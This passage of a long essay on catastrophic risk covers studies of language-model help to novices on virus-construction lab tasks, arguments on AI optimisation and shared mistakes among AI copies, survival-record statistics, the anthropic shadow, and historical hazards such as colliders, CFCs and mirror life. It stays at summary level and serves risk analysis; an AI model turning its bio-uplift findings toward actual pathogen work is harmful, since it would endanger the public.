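AI might be able to supply the skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, working on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

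The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Before the assignment, all participants had four hours of training in general AI use. The only other training they received was in safety. They even had to work out for themselves which materials to pick from the inventory.

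Three of the five tasks made up the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The group with AI did better on most tasks. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. More of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

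The trial could well have missed a real benefit, because so few people finished. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and the participants did each task separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish, so the result also doesn't show what share of novices could make a virus at home. Even so, five people with hardly any training and no AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so the barrier is lower than Aum Shinrikyo's failures might suggest.

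AI helps much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could.

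The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on practical technique. Both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work. This limits how much AI can help a would-be attacker now, but the limit might not last. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate doesn't cover AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work. They also tested models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

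A 1.4-fold improvement would not greatly increase the danger. In Sotos's model, if 1.4 times as many people could end civilisation, its expected lifetime would fall by a little under a third. But if the number of such people grew by that factor every year, it would be about 29 times as large after ten years. How quickly the help improves therefore matters more than how much it helped in one summer.

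### Why AI could be an exception to Kosoy's hypothesis

Kosoy's own worry about AI is more general. She didn't explain why her hypothesis was a bad sign for humanity's chances of surviving AI, but her later remarks suggest a reason. She thinks humanity can repair its mistakes as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. Until now, a small group's optimisation power has been limited by what a few human minds could work out. Advanced AI could remove that limit.

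Suppose one plan in a billion would trap humanity, and some group is looking for one. If its members can examine a thousand plans, they have a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. If their AI can examine a billion, the chance is 63 percent. A group with no wish to harm anyone could also be dangerous, because the plan that best achieves its goal may be unlike anything people have tried before, in which case past experience offers no evidence that it is safe.

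AI could weaken the second clause too. A million copies of one AI system might all have the same unusual idea on the same day, which rarely happens among a million people. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a dangerous plan that looked safe to one would probably look safe to the rest.

Still, Kosoy's hypothesis doesn't imply that AI must be fatal. In her sequence of increasingly strong learners, each one inherits what the previous one learned. An AI that had learned from people where the traps are, and had reason to avoid them, might be no more likely than people to fall into one. The danger is greatest if an AI inherits people's abilities without their reasons for caution.

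### What 81 years without nuclear war prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence that the world is fairly safe than one might expect.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is the same every year, and call it *p*. The chance of getting through 81 years is then

(1 − *p*)⁸¹

This falls below 5 percent when *p* is above about 3.6 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out only constant yearly risks above that. A risk of 3.6 percent a year would still leave humanity only about a 1 in 40 chance of getting through another century.

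| Years without the catastrophe | Highest constant yearly risk not excluded | Chance of another safe century at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Practically none |
| 81 | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 99.85% |

The middle column is an upper limit, and the true risk could be far lower. But surviving these 81 years is weak evidence about which of the more plausible risk levels is right. Humanity would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving them at a yearly risk of 1 percent, and a 92 percent chance at 0.1 percent. Someone who first thought the two levels equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one. Yet the chance of catastrophe in the next century is about 63 percent at the higher level and 10 percent at the lower.

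The risk has not been constant. If the crises of 1962 and 1983 each had a one-in-four chance of leading to war and there was no risk in any other year, humanity had a 56 percent chance of getting through both. A constant risk of about 0.7 percent a year, well within what the record allows, would give the same overall chance of survival. Studying how close the false alarms came to causing a war is a more useful way to narrow the range further than counting the quiet years.

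As the first row of the table shows, ten safe years with a new technology rule out only yearly risks above 26 percent. If small groups gain a new destructive ability next year, there will be no record of surviving it.

### Natural extinction

Humanity's record with natural dangers is far longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied the same reasoning to the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. They used it to put an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and undiscovered ones.

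"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the first rate, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far, and at the second, about a one-in-ten chance. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the second figure becomes 1 in 870,000. These limits are consistent with how long other mammals and early human species have lasted.

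Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that natural disasters will not end it soon. But they are evidence only about dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller since early humans lived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can give no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological warfare, which early humans never faced. The same is true of a new policy or invention, so this long survival cannot show that a small group's next experiment is safe.

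### The anthropic shadow

A deeper objection is that anyone who studies the past must belong to a species that has survived, however dangerous the world is. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) therefore argued in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that nearly 4 billion years of life on Earth do not by themselves show that the worst cosmic catastrophes are rare.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to work out how much difference this makes. The "anthropic shadow" is their name for the part of the possible past that nobody could observe because it would have left no observers. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption.

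Out of a thousand such worlds, five hundred have no eruption, and people survive in all of them. The other five hundred have one, and people survive in fifty. People therefore remain in 550 worlds, and only fifty of those, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took one in eleven as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. For catastrophes that nobody could survive, the factor is infinite, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history then deserve no confidence.

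They focused mainly on natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, for which most of the evidence comes from the Earth. One remedy is to look for evidence that does not depend on anyone having survived. For example, astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids directly instead of counting old craters.

### Why the shadow may not matter

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a great many generations have survived, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Both study Earth's geological record. Jill would have been alive to observe an eruption that wiped out everyone on Earth, so the shadow does not affect her evidence, and she can estimate the danger from the record in the ordinary way. Jack knows everything relevant that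 she knows, so Thomas concludes that he should reach the same estimate, even though he could not have lived to see a fatal eruption.

Thomas agrees that survivors will tend to find few eruptions in their past. But survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and humanity again has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Jack wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

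| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The argument for the shadow uses the second row but omits the first, which is much stronger. When both are included, the best estimate is the frequency in the record, 1 in 11. The factor of 5.5 is correct for a different question, which is how few eruptions survivors should expect to find if they already know the chance is 1 in 2.

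Survivors should treat their own survival as evidence, even though they could not have observed anything else, because ignoring it leads to bad decisions. Suppose a man must play Russian roulette twice with two identical-looking six-chamber revolvers, one holding a single bullet and the other holding five. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder, pulls the trigger and lives. If he learned nothing from this, he would have no reason to prefer either revolver for the second round. But a player who keeps the same revolver has a 36 percent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with 14 percent for one who switches.

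The question is not completely settled, because it depends partly on how people should reason about being one observer among many. The shadow can return if there are very many inhabited planets and we treat ourselves as randomly chosen from only the observers at the same stage of their planet's history. But it is hard to say which aliens are at the same stage as us, or why we should leave out the rest. Thomas admits his own view of such questions is controversial.

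For natural extinction, the answer makes little difference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for the shadow by testing several models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. Suppose this normally takes a million years, but extinction normally comes within a thousand. The few species that succeed will have done so unusually fast, so they will look back on only about a thousand years. Humanity looks back on at least 200,000, which is still strong evidence that the danger is low. In their simplest model, the shadow changes the limits by less than a factor of two.

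The limits on extinction risk fail only if humanity needed a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to become able to study its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Thomas thinks they needn't have corrected for the anthropic shadow even in that case, because scientists who discovered that humanity needed so long to develop would also have discovered that it survived that long, which is evidence of a low risk.

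The anthropic shadow makes even less difference for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could see that one had happened. In the formula from Ćirković and colleagues, the correction multiplies the estimated risk by at most 1 divided by the chance that humanity survives the event. If that chance is 90 percent, someone who accepts the anthropic shadow should raise the estimated risk of nuclear war by at most 11 percent. The main weakness of the nuclear record is that it covers only 81 years.

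## Whether dangers are recognised before they are sprung

People have no safety record for a danger they have just created, so they have to recognise it some other way. Kosoy wanted to describe a world in which people always learn enough about a trap before they reach it. Five cases give some idea of how close our world comes to this.

In the 1940s, physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire. Half a century later, others asked whether particle colliders, which smash pieces of atoms together, could destroy the Earth. The remaining cases are CFCs, recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) and mirror life (hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of ours).

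| Case | Who could have triggered it | When somebody recognised it | Knowledge needed | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | Leaders of the American bomb project | 1942, three years before the first test | Nuclear physics | Nothing had to, as the danger was not real |
| Colliders | Managers of a laboratory | 1999, about a year before start-up | Particle physics, astronomy | Nothing had to, as far as anyone can tell |
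| CFCs | A worldwide industry and its customers | 1974, 46 years after their invention | Chemistry of the upper atmosphere | National bans, then a treaty |
| Recombinant DNA | Any of a few dozen laboratories | 1971, before the first experiments | Microbiology | A pause, then safety rules |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | 1992, but no thorough study until 2024 | Immunology, ecology | It is still too hard to make |

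### Setting fire to the air

In the summer of 1942 a few physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build a nuclear weapon. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb might get hot enough to make the nitrogen in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this could not happen.

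Fusion in the air, like a fire, can keep going only if it produces heat faster than the heat escapes. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated that air at any temperature would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Their report dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they still allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They also called further work highly desirable, partly because there had been too few experiments.

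Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, and hardly any of those people knew that the project existed.

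So a very small group made a decision on everyone's behalf, and was right. It had three years' warning because anyone who knew enough physics to design the bomb also knew enough to ask Teller's question. Kosoy thinks later scares over physics experiments were similar, arising only because physicists already knew enough to point to specific dangers.

### The colliders

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but he seems to have set off another scare by mentioning *strangelets*, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that might, on some theories, convert any ordinary matter they touched into more of themselves. Wilczek called such a disaster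 "not plausible", but journalists were very interested.

Four physicists, including Wilczek, then reviewed the danger for the laboratory. Strangelets could destroy the Earth only if they existed, lasted long enough, carried a negative charge and could be made in the collider, and physicists thought most of these conditions unlikely. Cosmic rays had also been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that the disasters were "firmly excluded" and that there was no reason for delay. That was probably correct, but the reviewers were not outsiders. Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that a delay could have helped CERN, the rival European laboratory.

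Advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's original reassurance about black holes. Some new theories with extra dimensions implied that CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), could make tiny black holes. Physicists expected them to evaporate instantly, but nobody has ever seen a black hole evaporate.

The cosmic-ray argument was also incomplete. Anything cosmic rays create when they hit the Earth moves so fast that it might pass straight through, whereas a collider might create a black hole slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If these black holes were dangerous, cosmic rays would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers see many very old ones.

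For a while, one of the reasons for not worrying about black holes was a bad argument. People kept objecting, which is partly why physicists worked out a much better one to replace it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but according to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. It is difficult to be that sure of anything, including that the calculation is correct.

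Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain what is wrong with such numbers. A calculation gives the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. The theory could be false, the model could leave something out, or somebody could have made a slip. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

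Experts usually report only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million. The overall risk is about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so lowering the reported figure further would barely reduce the overall risk.

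A second argument helps a great deal if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 500 million. The argument from old stars was a second argument of roughly this kind for the LHC, because it does not require black holes to evaporate.

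Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954 an American bomb exploded with two and a half times the predicted force. The prediction would have been wrong even with perfect arithmetic, because the designers had assumed that the more common of the bomb's two forms of lithium would do almost nothing.

Kent made a related complaint about RHIC in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. Researchers can sensibly ignore an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right, but he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarmingly high when the whole world is at stake. One group of physicists had used cosmic rays to put the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, Kent noted, that bound still allowed an average of 120 deaths. He favoured having one team argue that an experiment is safe and another look for flaws in the argument.

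The second term also contains P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a billion too, the flaw hardly matters, so this reasoning doesn't forbid everything. A new flavour of ice cream, for example, needs no global safety review. But for a really new experiment, people can disagree about this chance by many orders of magnitude, and there is no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

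### CFCs

Early refrigerators used poisonous gases, and leaks sometimes killed whole families. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, identified CFCs as a replacement. Two years later he demonstrated their safety to an audience by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

When CFCs were introduced as refrigerants, they were an improvement by every test available. They hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen but also lets them survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields life from most ultraviolet light. Scientists worked out this chemistry only in the early 1970s. Even James Lovelock, who first measured CFCs in the open air, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable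 hazard.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning the next year. In 1985 the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent. No model had predicted this. Standard estimates put the loss at a few percent over many decades because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production, and they later strengthened the agreement to end production almost completely.

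Kosoy's critic cited CFCs as an example of people avoiding a trap by thinking. Kosoy called this weak evidence, because no small group could easily have destroyed humanity with CFCs and because, as far as she knew, people acted only once some damage was apparent. Neither would be true of a danger that people must handle correctly the first time.

She is slightly unfair on the second point. By the end of the 1970s, the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had restricted CFCs in spray cans based on theory alone. But world production later rose again, and the treaty came only after the ozone hole was discovered. Her main point therefore stands. The world had used CFCs for over forty years before anyone saw the problem, and could still fix it.

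Ozone loss was certainly worth preventing. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have gone by 2065. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that such a world would also be about 2.5°C hotter by the end of the century, because CFCs trap heat and the extra ultraviolet light would stunt plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide. Both models assume that production would have kept growing for decades, but people would probably have noticed more sunburn and acted sooner.

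Chemists recognised the danger of CFCs in time partly by luck. Bromine also destroys ozone, and each atom is far more destructive than one of chlorine, but nobody in 1928 chose chlorine for that reason. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said he thought that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

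Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when Midgley invented leaded petrol, his other famous invention. People went on selling it for almost a century, even though several workers who made the additive died in 1924 and Midgley himself had needed time off to recover from lead poisoning.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg was annoyed at first, but he asked around, found that nobody could rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

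Within two years the technique had become easy enough for many laboratories to use. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published the letter that began a pause in riskier experiments, and about 150 people attended the Asilomar meeting that ended the pause. They agreed that experiments judged riskier would need more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria that would die outside them. As ORF Middle East notes, these guidelines influenced the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

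The feared epidemics never came, even after the authorities relaxed the rules a few years later. The scientists had probably overestimated the danger, but the pause itself lasted less than a year, a short delay for learning how serious the danger was.

It is less clear that the method would work against a real trap. Many of the scientists knew one another and relied on public grants, so most had strong reasons to follow the rules. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques, and an agreement among scientists in California would not stop it.

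### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse them all at once, so mirror bacteria will exist only if somebody builds them.

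In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of ordinary bacteria. They pointed out that immune systems depend on handedness to recognise microbes, and might respond too weakly to mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drugs and resistant crops could prevent only part of the harm, because nobody could protect whole ecosystems. Most of the group had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves.

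The warning probably came at least ten years before anyone could create mirror life, which looks like excellent foresight, but the earlier history is less impressive. In *Opening remarks*, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* that said mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that its makers should consider this before starting. People kept discussing the risk informally, but WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) confirms that nobody assessed it thoroughly until the 2024 study. Meanwhile, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two projects that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells.

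A public agency was paying for early work on a possible trap 27 years after someone had published the objection to it. The most likely explanation is that the danger lay outside the researchers' own field, as it had with CFCs. People who are very good at making mirror molecules may know little about immune systems or soil.

There might also be no second warning about mirror life. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, expect few reliable early signs, and think that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. In that case, countries would not have years to negotiate, as they did after the ozone hole was discovered. In November 2026 Nield, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way of detecting mirror organisms, which would help with monitoring but would not by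 itself stop one from spreading.

The safeguards from Asilomar don't solve this. Adamala and colleagues accept that scientists could design mirror bacteria to die outside the laboratory, but they think someone else could fairly easily remove that weakness afterwards. They therefore want nobody to make even the weakened bacteria.

No research group is known to be trying to create mirror life, and BBC Science Focus, in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), reports estimates that it will be another 10 to 30 years before anyone could succeed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned in *Mirror Life* (March 2026) that further progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, allowing more people to attempt it. Kalra and colleagues think some scientists might go ahead because they don't believe the warnings or believe they can control the result.

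Governments and scientists have mostly responded by holding meetings, as the 2024 group asked. British experts held a roundtable in January 2025; the notes in the UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) are not official policy. A conference followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, and a workshop in Washington in September. The UN board wants a global forum to agree on red lines, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations. Other proposals include a worldwide moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell.

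One obstacle is disagreement over where to stop. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and almost nobody wants to ban them. The dispute is about the intermediate steps, particularly building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Some scientists think a mirror ribosome would be a useful tool, while others think nobody should build one.

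Scientists disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. He expects the bacteria to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. Speakers at a Washington workshop said that significant evidence was missing and that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, according to the National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

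Perrin may be right, but this uncertainty favours restraint. The reasoning of Ord and colleagues implies that an argument that mirror bacteria are safe would have to be almost certainly correct before anyone relied on it. The warning only has to be fairly plausible to justify waiting, because chemists can make the useful molecules without the bacteria and little is lost by the delay. Meanwhile, researchers can test how immune systems react to mirror molecules without building anything that reproduces.

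### Dangers missing from the list

Four of these five warnings came before anyone had done the thing in question, but two of those four dangers were almost certainly imaginary, scientists had overestimated a third, and nobody yet knows whether the fourth, mirror life, is real. Only the danger from CFCs has definitely proved real, and that warning came 46 years late.

The list is also a biased sample, since a danger can't appear on it until somebody has recognised it. If people noticed only half of all dangers in time, a list of the ones they noticed would look as encouraging as if they had noticed them all. The list can also understate how often people recognise dangers, because a scientist who thinks of one and quietly drops the experiment leaves nothing for historians to find. Berg might have done this if his technique had not spread.

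People usually discover an unrecognised danger when it does damage that somebody survives. The Australian mousepox researchers, for example, learned how lethal their modified virus was when it killed their mice.

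## Whether variety or coordination protects better

Kosoy's second clause is that large numbers of people rarely try the same unusual thing at once. A lack of coordination therefore protects against failures that require many people to make the same mistake. But it also makes failures that one actor can cause alone more likely, as the unilateralist's curse describes.

### Ten regions

Imagine ten regions that want to adopt a new way of farming. Any new method has a 10 percent chance of destroying the region that uses it. They can each try a different method or agree on one for everybody. The table gives the chance of losing all ten.

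| | Ten different methods | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| Failures stay local | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| One failure ruins everyone | 65% | 10% |

As with the hundred villages, separate experiments protect people when failures stay local and endanger them when failures spread.

Most kinds of activity fall somewhere between the rows, because a few failures spread and the rest do not. With *N* separate experimenters, variety is the safer choice as long as fewer than roughly one failure in *N* would spread. That limit is about one in ten for ten regions, one in 190 for two hundred countries, and one in a million for a million people with their own laboratories. So the more experimenters there are, the smaller the share of failures that can spread before coordination becomes safer.

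This rule counts only the loss of everyone and assumes that people choose a shared method no more wisely than they choose separate ones. The risk from a shared method might be below 10 percent if the regions pooled what they knew, or above it if one leader chose the method and dismissed his critics, as Mao did.

One compromise is to coordinate only on things whose failures spread and leave people free to differ about the rest, but this requires knowing in advance which failures will spread. For more than forty years after CFCs were invented, a leaking refrigerator looked like a purely local problem because people didn't know that the gas could damage the ozone layer.

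### Searching for oil

Variety protects people only if they try different things and then copy what works. These two steps can conflict, because people who hear about a success can copy it but may also stop looking for anything better.

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated a hundred problem-solvers working on a problem with many decent answers and very few excellent ones. In each round, a solver copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own answer and kept any improvement. When every solver could see every other, the group improved quickly but soon settled on one decent answer that no small change could improve. Good answers spread more slowly when each solver could see only a few neighbours, but the group did better in the long run.

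Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) then tried something similar with people, in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, and got the opposite result. Groups of sixteen searched a map for oil over fifteen rounds. Each player chose a spot, learned how much oil it held, and saw the choices and results of three other players. The players were linked in one of eight networks, where information took an average of 2.2 steps to pass between two players in the fastest and 3.87 in the slowest. Groups in the faster networks earned more, even though the maps had the features that were supposed to favour slower networks.

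The simulation modelled human copying incorrectly. According to *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), Mason and Watts's players copied one another only partly and imprecisely, which left enough variety for fast communication to help.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* reports a data science competition in which groups whose networks spread information more slowly found better solutions in every trial. Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic had already shown, in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, that in simulations the result depends on whom people copy. Slower networks do better if everyone copies the most successful person they can see, and faster ones do better if everyone copies whatever is most common among their contacts. A later model,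 *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), adds the possibility that people work on a problem together. In that model, close connections help people who mostly collaborate, but people who only copy often do worse than if they had never communicated.

The most extreme copying requires no communication. In He and colleagues' version of the oil game, the sixteen players were copies of one language model. Unless told otherwise, they tended to start at the centre of the map, so the group wasted much of its first round. One added sentence telling them to start at random raised the group's earnings by more than three times the difference in earnings between the best and worst networks. People who think alike can lose the benefits of variety in the same way, even if they never meet.

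In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) studied inventions that build on earlier ones. Groups of six tried to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of difficulty. Some groups worked all together, while others, as *Collective minds* describes, worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice. The divided groups got further and found complex solutions that the united ones never produced. Members of the united groups quickly copied whoever was ahead, so they lost other lines of work that might have been useful later.

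A review of such experiments, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, similarly concludes that knowledge accumulates more readily in groups that are large or only partly connected. This suggests that a civilisation does best when its parts are separate enough to keep trying different things but connected enough to learn each other's results.

### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

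The worst outcome in the oil game is a dry well. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game in which a group can lose everything (*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, 2008).

The experimenters put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone saw who had given what. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of that money. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

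| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Expected money left for someone who gives nothing and whose group fails | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who gave a fair share in a successful group kept €20. At a 10 percent risk, failure was therefore more profitable, and unsurprisingly every group failed. At 90 percent, success was worth five times as much as giving nothing and failing, yet half the groups still failed. These groups collected about €113 on average, so they were not indifferent, but some students had waited early on for others to give more, and the group could not quite make up the difference.

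These students knew how much they needed to contribute. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. Players in groups of ten could discuss targets and make pledges before contributing. When they knew that 150 units would prevent disaster, most groups succeeded. They did about as well when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. But when the amount needed could be anything from 100 to 200 units, the groups gave so little that disaster was practically certain.

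A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the disaster would cost each player €15 and a unit costs €1. If everyone knows the target and the group is one unit short, whoever supplies that unit spends €1 to save €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each unit within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays for it. Each player therefore does better by giving less, even though everyone would be better off if they all gave more.

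In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found a fairly sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided disaster when uncertainty about the threshold was small, but almost never when it was large. This weakens the case for relying on coordination to avoid traps, because people seldom know exactly where a trap begins. It is also a reason to value research that locates thresholds, even if it doesn't move them.

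In both games, disaster comes because too many people do too little. Anna Lou Abatayo and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite problem in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away, perhaps by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It could be cheap enough for one country to do alone. In their game, players represented countries that preferred different temperatures, and each could add cooling that affected all of them.

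If five countries want 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of cooling, the fifth can add all 5 itself, and the others cannot remove any. The economist Martin Weitzman called this "free driving", because the country that wants the most sets the level for all of them. If each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wanted and the cooling it got, the losses add up to 30 at 5 units, compared with 10 if the countries had settled on 3.

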